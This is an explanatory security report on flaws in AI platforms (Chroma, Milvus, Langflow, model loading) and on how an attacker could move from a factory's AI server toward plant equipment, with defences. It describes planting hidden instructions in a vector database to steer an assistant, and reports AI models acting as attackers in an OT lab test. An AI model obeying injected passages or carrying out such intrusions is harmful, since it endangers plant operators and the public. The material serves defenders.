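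Security companies can easily run a decoy Langflow server to detect attacks, but a convincing decoy of a factory's private assistant is much harder to build. If somebody used a doctored manual to steal one company's keys through LangChain, the theft might never appear in public data. The absence of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has exploited the LangChain and LangGraph flaws.

The decoys do show what attackers want from Langflow servers. Reiter and colleagues followed two attackers. One got in eight days after the decoy went online, installed remote-access software and ran a program that collected credentials. The other installed cryptocurrency-mining software, switched off the server's audit log and used the server to look for further targets. Trend Micro's *Cryptomining mit neuem Verbreitungsweg* describes another mining campaign, in which attackers got in through CVE-2026-33017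 and disabled security controls. None of these attackers seems to have been interested in industrial equipment.

Other attackers try to exploit CVE-2026-33497, a flaw in Langflow versions before 1.7.1 that lets anyone read any file Langflow can open. CrowdSec recorded attempts from 275 internet addresses in the last two weeks of August. One such file contains the key that Langflow uses to sign login tokens. An attacker with this key could forge a login and submit code like any other user, so the key has to be replaced after the update. If the factory's connector ran inside Langflow, the attacker might also be able to read the historian's certificate directly.

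Most of these attacks reached servers open to the internet, and VulnCheck could still see hundreds of vulnerable ones. An internal network blocks such direct requests, but an engineer's browser can reach both the factory's server and the public web. CVE-2025-34291, which CISA listed in May 2026, is a failure to check which website a request comes from. A flaw of this kind lets a malicious web page send requests to Langflow through a logged-in engineer's browser.

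## Flaws in vector databases and in how they load models

A vector database stores text and searches it by meaning, using lists of numbers that an embedding model produces. Some databases load that model themselves, and loading a model can run code that comes with it. A flaw in Chroma, CVE-2026-45829, lets anyone who can reach a certain kind of Chroma server choose the model it loads, without logging in.

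Other flaws in Chroma and Milvus expose the stored data without giving an attacker control of the server. In the factory, an attacker could still use them to change what the assistant reads about pump 12.

### Why loading a model can run code

An embedding model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers learned in training. A program that runs the model also needs code that combines them. A library such as transformers includes this code for common designs. Developers with an unusual design can publish their own Python files next to the weights on Hugging Face, and the library can download and run them.

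The library does this only if the program sets the "trust_remote_code" option to true, which some models require. Whoever controls the model's page can then run code on every machine that loads the model this way, including code unrelated to embedding text.

Chroma supports many embedding models because one may work best on technical documentation and another on short questions or on text in several languages. A program that creates a collection, Chroma's term for a set of stored documents, can therefore name a model and supply settings for loading it.

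### How Chroma loads a model before checking the login

As Tonglet (2026) explains in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, Chroma's Python server trusts the model name in a request and acts on it too early. Tonglet works for HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI systems. An attack goes like this:

1. The attacker publishes a model on Hugging Face with hostile Python code among its files.
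2. The attacker asks the Chroma server to create a collection, naming that model and turning on trust_remote_code. The request contains no login.
3. The server checks only that each setting is a simple value, such as a number or true/false, so the option passes.
4. The server downloads the model and loads it, which runs the attacker's code.
5. The server checks the login, finds none and returns an error.

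To an outside observer, this looks like a failed request. Chroma's built-in documentation page also marks the request as requiring a login, so an administrator who had turned on authentication would have good reason to think the server was protected.

The attacker's code runs with the Chroma server's permissions, so it can read the server's environment variables, any secrets available to the server and all the data it stores on disk. If the factory ran Chroma under the same account as the connector, the attacker could also take the historian's certificate. If Chroma ran in its own container, the attacker would at first have access to the manuals but would need another way to reach the connector.

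The factory cannot protect itself by choosing a safe embedding model or by computing embeddings outside Chroma, because the attacker names a different model in the request. Three of Chroma's embedding functions pass the dangerous option on to the library that loads the model. The attack would presumably fail at that step on a server without those libraries, but AI platforms often have them installed for other reasons.

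Many reports give the flaw a severity score of 10, the maximum, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026) gives 9.3. OSV's score is lower because nobody had reported attacks, although a demonstration was public. Without that adjustment, the same ratings produce a 10.

### Which Chroma installations are vulnerable

Only one of the several ways to run Chroma has this flaw. Since version 1.0.0, the usual command for starting a server, "chroma run", has used a newer program written in Rust, as have the ready-made images on Docker Hub, a public library of containers. Tonglet found that this Rust server is not affected.

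| How Chroma runs | Exposure to CVE-2026-45829 |
|---|---|
| Inside the application's own Python program | No separate server to receive the attacker's request |
| Rust server, from "chroma run" or a Docker Hub image since 1.0.0 | Not affected |
| Python server, versions 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 | Vulnerable to anyone who can reach its port |

The Python server has an older interface, V1, that contains the same mistake and that administrators cannot turn off. Blocking only the newer interface's address for creating collections would therefore leave the server open to attack through V1.

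The factory's administrators need to find out whether they run the Rust server or the Python one, and they cannot determine this from the version number. The PyPI package contains both, so a scanner that compares versions with a list of CVEs would give the same warning for either.

### What the 73% figure measures

SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* reports that roughly 73% of internet-accessible Chroma deployments are affected. The figure comes from Tonglet, who more carefully states that 73% of the Chroma servers found through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, ran version 1.0.0 or later.

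The 73% is a share of the Chroma servers already exposed to the internet, not of all Chroma servers, and it does not cover servers on internal networks like the factory's. Tonglet gives no total, so the percentage cannot be turned into a number of machines.

Even among exposed servers, the vulnerable share is probably below 73%. The vulnerable Python server and the unaffected Rust server share version numbers, and Tonglet does not mention excluding the Rust ones. Suppose the search found 1,000 servers and 730 ran version 1.0.0 or later. If one in five of those 730 used the Python server, only 146 would be vulnerable, or about 15% of the total. The one-in-five share is invented, but the true figure could plausibly be far below 73% because the standard images include the Rust server.

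### Six months without a fix

HiddenLayer first reported the flaw to Chroma on 17 February 2026. It tried again on 24 February, on 5 March through an industry group for sharing security information, and on 16 April through every earlier channel and social media. It received no reply and published its findings on 18 May, 90 days after the first report. According to SecurityWeek, an independent researcher known as Azraelxuemo also said that Chroma never answered their report in November 2025.

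The project released nine new versions between HiddenLayer's first report and its publication, according to the release dates in Snyk's *chromadb*. The last, 1.5.9, came out on 5 May and still had the flaw.

Releases then stopped. PyPI's *Chroma* describes new versions every Monday, but 1.5.9 was still the latest in late October. Snyk recorded no change to the source code for three months and 410 proposed changes awaiting a decision, though its automatic assessment still rated the project's maintenance "sustainable". In mid-November, OSV's *Vulnerability Database* listed no fix.

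Chroma has not commented, so its reasons are unknown. The company may regard the Python server as obsolete now that its standard installation uses Rust. But administrators who still run the Python server need to know that, and adding a warning to the documentation would take little effort.

Since no fix is available, Tonglet recommends moving to the Rust server, or at least letting only trusted machines reach the Python server's port. The factory could do both, since the assistant's framework is probably the only program that needs to reach the database. If a new release appears after such a long gap, the factory should check that it is genuine before installing it. None of the files in version 1.5.9 has an attestation, so a missing attestation would not be a sign that the new release is malicious.

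Companies may also have Chroma without having chosen it. OSV's list includes versions of Open WebUI, a chat interface for language models, packaged by the Linux software supplier Chainguard. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45833* lists components of the company's OpenShift AI and Enterprise Linux AI products as affected by a related Chroma flaw. These listings show that the products contain the vulnerable software, but not that an attacker can reach it, since a product might use Chroma only inside its own program.

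### What a logged-in user can do in Chroma

Checking the login before loading the model would not make Chroma safe. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes CVE-2026-45833, which lets a user with permission to update a collection replace its embedding model with a hostile one. The Python server checks the login here, but then loads the model in the same way and runs its code.

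Tonglet proposed fixing the first flaw by moving the login check and removing the dangerous settings from requests that create a collection. Chroma would also have to remove them from update requests to close this second route. Going back to an older version does not help much, because the second flaw dates back to version 0.4.17, while the first, which can be exploited without a login, began with 1.0.0.

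In the factory, the orchestration framework has a login for the Chroma database. A credential stealer on the framework's server could take that login, and an attacker could use it to run code on the Chroma server too. HiddenLayer scores this flaw at 9.4, higher than OSV's 9.3 for the flaw that needs no login. The order is misleading because only OSV's score includes the reduction for a lack of reported attacks.

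HiddenLayer also found four flaws that expose data without running code. They matter when several tenants (separate customers or departments) share one Chroma server. For example, the factory might store its maintenance manuals and personnel records on the same server, with a different login for each.

HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) explains that Chroma's only built-in system of user roles checks whether a user has a permission, but not which tenant the permission is for. A user allowed to read one tenant's maintenance manuals can therefore also read another tenant's personnel records. Chroma's official examples all use this system, so an administrator who followed them would have the same problem.

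An administrator could write a stricter replacement, but according to HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026), it could not enforce tenant separation in the V1 interface, because V1 does not indicate to the permission system which tenant a request concerns.

HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) found that the Rust server looks up a collection by its identifier alone. Any logged-in user who knows the identifier can read, change or delete another tenant's collection. The identifiers are long and hard to guess, so an attacker would normally have to find one in a log or an application's settings. The Python server has the same flaw.

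Moving to the Rust server is still worthwhile, because it removes the flaw that lets attackers run code without logging in. But the factory should not rely on Chroma to keep tenants apart. A separate server for each set of documents would be safer.

### How attackers get past Milvus' login

Two recent flaws in Milvus let an attacker bypass the login and do not involve loading models. Administrators have to turn the login on, and if they haven't, anyone who can reach the database already has full access.

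The first, CVE-2025-64513, concerns how Milvus recognises its own components. Milvus consists of several programs, including a proxy that receives requests and checks logins. The proxy lets the other Milvus programs skip this check, and it recognised them by a header, a labelled field sent with a request. The header's expected value was the same everywhere and appeared in Milvus' public source code, so an outsider could copy it.

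An attacker who did so became an administrator of the database and could read, change or delete every collection and manage user accounts. The flaw did not by itself let them run programs on the server. Milvus' developers fixed it in November 2025, in versions 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5.

The second, CVE-2026-26190, concerns management port 9091, which Milvus opens by default so that other programs can check its health and performance. Milvus also offered two functions on that port that were more powerful than these checks.

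One was an interface for working with the stored data and user accounts, which required no login on this port. It gave an attacker much the same control over the database as the false header did.

The other was a debugging function that evaluates expressions, which are short pieces of code that inspect or change the running program. It did require a token, but by default Milvus took the token from a configuration setting that has the same published value in every new installation, so an attacker could look it up.

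Evaluating expressions gives an attacker more than data access, but it is not the same as being able to run any program on the machine, because expressions work on Milvus' internal objects. They could reveal passwords in Milvus' settings, and an attacker who can change where the server writes its files may be able to use that to run code. The factory should therefore treat the flaw as possible remote code execution (RCE).

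Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fixed the second flaw in February 2026. A factory that had installed 2.6.5 to fix the first flaw would have needed another update three months later. Blocking port 9091 protects an older server from the second flaw but not from the first, because the false header works on the port that applications normally use.

The table compares the flaws by what an attacker needs and gets.

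| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45829 | Network access to the Python server | Code execution |
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45833 | A login that may update a collection | Code execution |
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45830 (Python) and CVE-2026-8828 (Rust) | A login and a collection's identifier | Another tenant's data |
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45831 | A login with a role for one tenant | The same permissions for every tenant |
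| Chroma, CVE-2026-45832 | A login and the V1 interface | Data of other tenants |
| Milvus, CVE-2025-64513 | Network access to the proxy | Administrator's control of the data |
| Milvus, CVE-2026-26190 | Network access to port 9091 | Control of the data, and possibly code execution |

Control of the data can indirectly lead to code execution. An attacker who can write to the factory's collections can add a passage with hidden instructions straight to the database, without having to get a doctored manual accepted. The framework would then send that passage to the model as if it came from the manual. If the framework also had an unpatched flaw like the ones in LangChain, the model's reply could expose secrets. Even without such a flaw, the attacker could change the recommended bearing temperature, so that an engineer who asked for it could get the wrong value.

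### Default settings in other databases

Most of these attacks start with a connection to the database, so two default settings matter a great deal: whether it requires a login and which network addresses it listens on. A server that listens on all addresses accepts connections from any machine that can reach it, while one that listens only on "localhost" accepts them only from programs on the same machine.

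Qdrant and PostgreSQL are useful comparisons for Chroma and Milvus. Qdrant is another open-source vector database, and PostgreSQL is a general-purpose database that can search by meaning with the pgvector add-on.

| Database | Login required by default | Where it listens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Chroma | No | Localhost with "chroma run", all addresses in the Docker image |
| Milvus | No | All addresses |
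| Qdrant | No | All addresses |
| PostgreSQL with pgvector | Refuses other machines until an administrator allows them | Localhost |

PostgreSQL's defaults are the safest because an administrator has to change two settings before another machine can connect. With Qdrant and Milvus, the administrator has to remember to restrict access. The newer databases probably have open defaults to make a first trial easy, but a trial installation can end up in production with its settings unchanged.

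A program that listens on all addresses inside a container is unreachable from outside until someone publishes its port. Docker's usual command for publishing a port opens it on all the host machine's addresses unless the administrator specifies an address. The factory's staff should therefore test the port from another machine instead of relying on the database's own settings.

The address a server listens on can determine whether attackers can exploit a serious flaw. LMCache, which stores a language model's intermediate results for reuse, has a flaw that lets attackers run code without logging in. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), attackers can exploit it when LMCache's multiprocess server listens on an address that other machines can reach. No fix existed in October.

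### Pickle files and safer model formats

The file that holds a model's weights can also contain hostile code. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, traditionally saves weights with pickle, the format that made LangGraph's cache dangerous. A pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens it, even if the program never uses the model.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, removes this risk by storing only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so the file contains no code to run. Many popular models are now available in this format, and the factory could refuse any embedding model that is not.

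PyTorch has also made pickle files less dangerous. Since version 2.6, it rejects files by default if they contain anything beyond weights and a few approved object types. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run code even with the option turned on.

A safe file format would not have stopped the attack on Chroma, because the hostile code is in separate Python files next to the weights. When trust_remote_code is on, the library runs those files whatever format the weights are in. The factory therefore needs both to use weights in safetensors format and to turn trust_remote_code off.

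The programs that load models can have flaws too. llama-cpp-python, a library for running language models, reads GGUF files, which can include a template for laying out a conversation. The library once processed that template with Jinja2 without a sandbox, so a malicious model file could run code (CVE-2024-34359). In June 2026, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported another flaw that let malicious models run code.

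Tonglet recommends scanning models before they reach any server, because hostile Python files have recognisable features. This seems sensible, though HiddenLayer sells such scanning, and a scanner can miss code that its makers have not seen. A company that needs only one embedding model can avoid most of the problem by choosing one that requires no extra code.

The factory also has to make sure it keeps getting the same model. Programs usually request a model by publisher and model name, and the files behind that name can change. Someone might steal the publisher's account or register the name after the publisher gives it up. Unit 42's *Model Namespace Reuse* examines the second problem. Hugging Face lets a program request one exact revision of a model, much as a lock file fixes the version of a package. The factory could go further by downloading that revision once, checking it, and having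 the server load the local copy.

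## From a compromised AI server to industrial equipment

Suppose one of these attacks works and the attacker can run code on the factory's AI server. The attacker is now on the business network and has a certificate for the historian, but has no approved path to the controller of pump 12. To get further, the attacker needs another login, another flaw or a connection that somebody left open.

An attacker can also do harm without reaching the controller. The table ranks four results, roughly from least to most serious.

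| Result | Example in the factory | What the attacker has to control |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | The attacker learns which equipment the factory has and how hard it runs | The AI server |
| Misleading operators | An engineer sees a normal bearing temperature and postpones a repair | The assistant's answers, the historian's records or the operators' screens |
| Stopping production | Operator stations fail, or the factory shuts them down as a precaution | Plant computers, or business systems that production depends on |
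| Changing control | The pump runs at a speed the attacker chose | The controller, or a system that may send it commands |

### What the attacker can do from the AI server

The certificate lets the attacker read all the historian data the assistant has access to, which may be more than the assistant uses. The assistant might only query pump data, but if its certificate covers every sensor, the attacker can copy all the readings. Together with the manuals in the vector database, these readings show what equipment the factory has and when it runs close to its limits, which would help someone plan a later attack.

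The attacker's code can also change the assistant's answers by editing the readings before the engineer sees them, so the attacker does not need prompt injection. For example, the assistant could report that the bearing temperature has stayed level when it has been climbing since Monday.

This works only if the engineer relies on the assistant. The operators' screens get their data from the control system, so they would still show the rising temperature, and an alarm would still sound if the temperature went too high. The danger is greatest with slow faults that have not yet set off an alarm, which are the faults a maintenance assistant is supposed to help find.

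### Through the historian and other connectors

An attacker with write access to the historian could store false readings and mislead even people who never use the assistant. In some plants, an optimisation program also reads the stored data and automatically sends new target values to the control system. A false reading in those plants could change how the equipment runs, within whatever limits the engineers have set in the controller.

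The attacker would need a flaw in the historian's software or an administrator's login to run code on the historian itself, and the assistant's certificate provides neither. Running code there would give the attacker control of a level 3 machine that already exchanges data with the plant's supervisory systems. If those connections carry only readings, the attacker could still falsify records but would have to find another way to send commands.

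An attacker can skip these steps if the assistant has a connector that can already change equipment settings, such as the WinCC OA connector with its write tools turned on.

### Cloud accounts and remote access

Cloud logins were among the main targets of the credential stealers in the agent-framework and LiteLLM attacks. A stolen cloud login can give an attacker access to plant data or devices only if the company also uses that account for them. If the factory copies sensor readings to cloud storage, the attacker might read the copies. If it also manages devices in the plant from the cloud, the attacker could install software on them, provided the account has enough rights.

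Remote access can offer a more direct route to the equipment. Engineers and equipment suppliers often connect to a plant from outside to fix problems. An attacker who finds one of their logins in a settings file on the AI server could use it to connect too, if the attacker can reach the remote-access system and that system accepts a password without a second proof of identity. The attacker can then do whatever the login's owner can, which may include stopping a machine or rewriting a controller's program.

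### From a management server to devices in the plant

Many plants collect and process data on edge devices, small computers near the machines. In Siemens' system, Industrial Edge, administrators manage these devices from a server called Industrial Edge Management. That server has connections into the plant, so an attacker on the AI server might reach the devices through it even if the firewall blocks every direct connection from the AI server to the devices.

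Siemens' *SSA-609469*, an advisory from April 2026, describes a flaw in how the management server handled remote connections to devices. In the factory, an attack would go like this:

1. The attacker reaches the management server from the AI server, over the business network.
2. The attacker works out which port and which request header the management server uses for remote connections.
3. The attacker sends a request in the name of a legitimate user, and the management server does not check the login properly.
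4. If an administrator has turned on remote connections for a device, the management server opens a tunnel to it.
5. The attacker can now exchange data with a device inside the plant, but still has to get past the device's own security, such as the logins of its apps.

Siemens gives this flaw, CVE-2026-33892, a CVSS score of 7.1. In scoring it, Siemens assumed limited damage, which makes sense because the tunnel gives the attacker a route to the device but not control of it. Siemens also assumed that the attack requires some action by a legitimate user, but does not explain in its advisory what the user has to do.

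The tunnel is more useful to an attacker if the device also has a flaw. CISA's *Siemens Industrial Edge Device Kit* (2026) describes a flaw in the software kit for such devices that lets an attacker without a login impersonate a legitimate user. Siemens has fixed versions 1.24 and 1.25 of the kit but plans no fix for versions 1.5 to 1.23. An attacker might therefore use the management server's flaw to reach an old device and the kit's flaw to get into it. Siemens' April advisory does not mention this combination, so it is a possibility for the factory to check rather than a known attack.

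### When the office and the plant share logins

Companies often use one identity service to check logins for many systems. If plant systems also rely on it, an attacker who takes over an engineer's account can log in to them as that engineer. Security staff may not notice, because the login looks ordinary.

Siemens' Industrial Edge Management uses a third-party identity program called Keycloak. According to Siemens' *SSA-503852*, published in September 2026, a flaw in Keycloak let anyone reset any user's password without clicking the link in the verification email, and so take over the account.

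This flaw, which has a score of 9.1, is probably more dangerous to a plant than the April flaw. The April flaw gave an attacker a tunnel to the device, but the attacker still had to get past the device's own logins. With an administrator's account on the management server, an attacker would have all of that administrator's rights over the devices.

Siemens protected its own cloud service with firewall rules on 26 August and fixed it on 2 September, six days before it published the advisory. Customers who run their own management server had to update it themselves. A factory that had installed version 1.15.17 because of the April flaw now needed version 1.15.20.

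Siemens said that for customers who could not update right away, the most effective measure was to block direct internet access to the management server. This would not stop an attacker who is already on the factory's AI server, because that server is inside the company's network. Turning off the password-reset function, which Siemens also suggests, would stop attacks from both the internet and the AI server.

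A company-wide directory of accounts, such as Microsoft's Active Directory, creates the same risk on a larger scale. If the plant's operator stations belong to the office's directory, that directory's administrators can normally log in to them. The AI server should not store an administrator's credentials, but an attacker who controls the server might steal them when an administrator logs in, for example to find out why it is slow.

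Shared logins can also make several barriers fail at once. In a hypothetical example, an attacker has to get past the industrial DMZ, the historian and an operator station, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. If the barriers fail independently, all three fail one time in 1,000. If one administrator's account opens all three, and the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of stealing it, the chance of getting through is at least one in ten.

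### Industrial gateways with no login

An industrial gateway passes data between machines and business systems. It is unrelated to the model gateway on the AI server. One example is Siemens' SIMATIC IoT2050 Advanced, which gHale (2026) describes in *Siemens Fixes SIMATIC IoT2050 Advanced* as a link between factory equipment and a company's IT and cloud systems.

Some of these gateways run Node-RED, a free tool for connecting devices. Knake (2026), in *After Supermarket Freezers, Factories Next?*, explains that users link blocks in a diagram, much as Langflow users do, and that one block can run any command on the device. Node-RED did not require a login on the affected gateways, so anyone who could reach its web page could add that block. Siemens disclosed the problem, CVE-2026-58115, in August 2026 with the maximum CVSS score of 10. Knake points out that the fault is in the gateways rather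 than in Node-RED's code.

Attackers started trying to exploit the Siemens IoT2050 flaw on 30 October. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Siemens IoT2050 Flaw to Plant Remote Command Backdoors* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, which also ran the decoy Langflow servers, recorded attempts to install a botnet program on its decoys. Other requests added a backdoor to Node-RED that would let the attacker send commands later, even after a restart.

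These attacks may not have been aimed at factories. The attackers' botnet program was for AMD64 processors, the kind in ordinary PCs and servers, so it would not have run on a real IoT2050 gateway, which has an Arm processor. The Arm processor would not have stopped the backdoor in Node-RED from running.

Knake searched Shodan and got more than 19,000 results for Node-RED. Almost a third came from a handful of systems, and Knake estimates that several thousand installations are reachable. Some of those probably belong to hobbyists, who use Node-RED in smart homes.

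An attacker on the factory's AI server could also reach gateways that Shodan cannot detect. If the firewall lets business systems open the gateway's Node-RED page, the attacker can use the page to read machine data. If the gateway can also write to the machines, the attacker can send them commands. The factory can prevent this by updating to version 4.3.4.1 or later, adding a login, or removing Node-RED if nobody uses it.

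### AI software inside the plant

A factory may also run AI software inside the plant, for example to find defects on a production line or warn that a motor is about to fail. These programs usually contain a small predictive model rather than a language model, but their makers also build them from outside components. An attacker who takes one over is already past the boundary between the business network and the plant.

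Siemens' AI Lightweight Inference Server is software for running trained models. AhnLab's *Siemens Product Family June 2026 Routine Security Update Advisory* (2026) lists it among the products affected by vulnerabilities that Siemens addressed that month. The vulnerable component was OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library that many Siemens products unrelated to AI also use.

Siemens' *SSA-434797* explains the flaw, CVE-2025-15467, in how OpenSSL handles encrypted messages in CMS, a format that some encrypted email uses. OpenSSL copied one value from the message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. An oversized value overwrites neighbouring memory, which can crash the program or possibly let an attacker run code. An attacker does not need a valid key because OpenSSL made this copy before checking whether the message was genuine.

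The attacker still needs a way to get such a message to the program. If the factory's inference server never reads CMS messages from outsiders, an attacker can't trigger the faulty code it contains. Siemens assumes that a user has to take some action first and gives a score of 8.8. Without that assumption, the same ratings give 9.8, the score AhnLab reports.

Siemens does not plan to fix the inference server. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), an entry in a database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, dates the flaw's public record to 27 January and lists every version of the product as affected. Siemens published its advisory 133 days later, on 9 June, and changed the product's status to "no fix planned" on 8 September. In November it clarified that it also plans no fix for packages for SIMATIC eaSie, its digital assistant for plant staff.

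Customers cannot easily fix the product themselves because OpenSSL is bundled with it. They can limit which machines may send data to the inference server, or stop using the server.

Node.js, which runs Node-RED and many other server applications, includes another shared library, Brotli, for compressing data. gHale (2026), in *Siemens Updates Industrial Automation Software Products*, reports that the Node.js developers fixed a critical flaw in Node.js' copy of Brotli on 21 October 2026. The flaw might let an attacker run code by sending specially made compressed data.

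The risk varied a lot within Industrial Edge. *Siemens Updates Industrial Edge Management* (gHale, 2026) reports that the management server contains Brotli but does not use or expose the faulty function, so customers with no extra applications did not have to do anything. Several add-on applications needed updates, including one for setting up OPC UA connections, which the factory's assistant also uses. Two others had no fix by 12 November. Siemens told customers to stop one and, for the other, to uninstall all management applications and put the server behind a firewall.

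The damage an attacker can do from AI software inside the plant depends on who or what uses the software's results. If engineers read the results, the attacker can hide a real fault or report a false one. If the results go straight to a controller, for example to balance the load between machines, the attacker can affect the equipment directly. CISA and ASD's ACSC also list bypassed safety processes as a risk of using AI in OT.

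### How fast an attacker could cross the network

Attackers have usually needed time and an understanding of industrial equipment to move from a business server to a controller. In October 2026, the US consulting company Booz Allen published a test of whether AI agents could do this work. The AI models in the test were the attackers, not the target.

*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated network that Booz Allen built in its Virginia laboratory to resemble a manufacturing plant. The network had hundreds of IT and OT devices in layered zones, including real controllers, a SCADA system, sensors, a motor drive and a robot arm. The models received the network boundaries but no code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems.

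The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen set, and in the last test one took control of the robot arm and moved it. In one run, a model needed just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network into the control zone and start acting there. An attack on the factory at that speed could finish before anyone read the first alert.

The 16 minutes come from a single run. They do not measure how long it takes to cause damage, because the models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) puts the starting point at a perimeter compromise, so the figure leaves out the time an attacker would spend preparing a malicious release and waiting for the factory to install it. "Eight out of eight" counts objectives, not attempts, so it is not a success rate.

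The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal protocols, so a plant that has changed its passwords might take longer to compromise. Firewalls, network separation and security software slowed the models or raised alerts. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a remote motor start. The models often found another way, but these results suggest that settings on the equipment itself can still hinder an attacker who has crossed the network.

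In the laboratory, a single SCADA gateway had open, logged-in connections to 14 OT devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Anyone who took over that gateway could reach all 14 without another password. To judge their own connectors, the factory's staff could check whether their historian has similar connections and whether any of them accept commands.

Booz Allen sells protection against such attacks, and ExecutiveBiz reports that it presented the test alongside a new product that tries to lure attackers' AI agents away from real systems. The company therefore has a reason to stress how fast the models were. A test that another organisation ran on its own plant network would be stronger evidence.

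### What has happened in real attacks

The published analyses of the agent-framework, LiteLLM and Langflow attacks describe stolen credentials, misuse of AI accounts and cryptocurrency mining, but no attacker who went on to reach control equipment. This is only mildly reassuring, because much of the evidence comes from build systems and decoy servers, where researchers would not see an attacker move on to a factory.

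The nearest evidence comes from attacks that started in ordinary business systems. In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had broken into the business networks of three distribution companies using infected email attachments and stolen staff logins. They then used the logins to connect remotely to the control systems and open circuit breakers. An attacker on the factory's AI server would start from a similar position, and could do the same if the factory's remote access accepted a stolen password.

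In May 2021, ransomware infected the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company had no known break-in to its control system, but it shut down the pipeline as a precaution, and the pipeline stayed shut for about five days. A factory that found a backdoor on its AI server might have to make a similar decision, especially if it could not tell whether the attacker had used the server's connection to the historian.

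More recently, attackers have used AI to look for a way into industrial systems. Pogorelec cites a May 2026 report by Dragos, an industrial security company, about an attacker who used commercial AI models, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government organisations. The AI mapped their networks and identified a water-sector management interface as a possible route to operational technology (OT). Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

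Other attackers have caused physical damage. Pogorelec reports that over roughly six months in 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Knake describes an attack on the night of 11 October in which intruders remotely switched refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets to defrost mode and set the temperature on refrigerated shelves to around 50°C. The French government counted about 700 affected stores.

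Knake attributes the supermarket attack to unprotected control interfaces exposed to the internet. As long as such interfaces exist, an attacker who wants to cause physical damage has an easier route than a malicious Python package. The package is a bigger concern for a factory that has already closed the easier routes. A widely used package can also give attackers access to thousands of companies at once, some of which will have plants.

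### What can break the chain

An attacker who controls the AI server must complete several steps to reach the pump's controller, and the plant only has to block one of them. A well-designed plant can arguably block the first. If the historian sends copies of its readings to the business side through a data diode, a device whose hardware carries data in only one direction, the AI server cannot send anything back. The attacker then cannot use a stolen historian certificate from that server, however many packages they have compromised.

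A data diode protects only the connection it is on. If the same plant lets suppliers connect remotely or runs a management server for edge devices, the attacker can try those connections instead. The attacker can still alter the copied readings and mislead an engineer about pump 12. If AI software runs inside the plant, someone has to bring in its updates, and one of them could be malicious.

Even an attacker who controls the pump may not be able to cause an accident. Plants with dangerous processes usually have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and controllers, that shuts equipment down when a pressure or temperature passes a fixed limit. If the attacker runs the pump too fast, the safety system should stop it before anything bursts, as long as the attacker cannot change the safety system too.

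In 2017, attackers gained access to the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, using malware that researchers later named Triton. They reached them through an engineering workstation that could connect to the controllers, and someone had left the controllers' key switch in the position that allows reprogramming. The attack triggered a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down safely.

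The plant still lost production because of that shutdown. An attacker who only wants to stop the plant could push the pump past its limit so that the safety system turns it off.

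## Vetting packages before they are installed

The factory can keep a malicious release off its AI server by limiting which versions the server accepts, or by examining each release before installing it. Limiting versions would have worked better against the attacks of 2026, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising hostile code.

### Lock files with hashes

A lock file lists the exact version of every package to install, including transitive dependencies, with a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so changing the file changes the hash. The installer calculates the hash of each download and stops if any hash differs from the one in the lock file.

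The factory's developer could set this up as follows:

1. The developer lists the four packages the assistant needs directly.
2. A locking tool works out the full set and writes the lock file. PyPI suggests "uv lock" (uv is a newer alternative to pip), "pip-compile --generate-hashes" or pipenv.
3. A colleague reviews the lock file, and the developer stores it with the assistant's source code.
4. The server installs only what the lock file lists. With pip, the option "--require-hashes" makes it refuse any package that has no hash.

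The older command "pip freeze" is not a substitute, because it records version numbers without hashes. PyPI doesn't let a publisher replace a file, but a publisher can add files to an existing release, such as a wheel for another operating system. Someone with a stolen token could therefore add a malicious wheel to a version that people already trust. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about software and AI, reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Checking hashes guards against files added during those first 14 days, and it also detects a file that someone altered on a company's own package server.

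When Willison tried pip's new "lock" command on just two packages, it wrote a 519-line lock file. Nobody will read the whole lock file for an AI platform, so reviewers should concentrate on what changed since the last version.

A lock file protects the factory only until someone updates it. If the developer had updated it at 21:00 UTC on 17 November, the file could have recorded the malicious agent-framework 1.26.1, along with a hash that matched it. Tools such as Renovate can propose these updates automatically, so a person should approve them before any machine installs the new versions.

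The Python lock file also leaves out Docker images. The equivalent for an image is its digest, a hash that identifies one exact image. Dholakia writes in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that, after the March attack, LiteLLM stopped allowing changes to its numbered Docker labels once they were published. This could not help people who used "latest" in October, because that label is supposed to move to each new image. Cornelißen therefore recommends requesting images by digest.

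### A waiting period for new releases

A dependency cooldown is a waiting period during which the installer ignores new files on PyPI and picks an older release instead. It also applies to transitive dependencies. PyPI records the upload time itself, so an attacker cannot make a new release look old.

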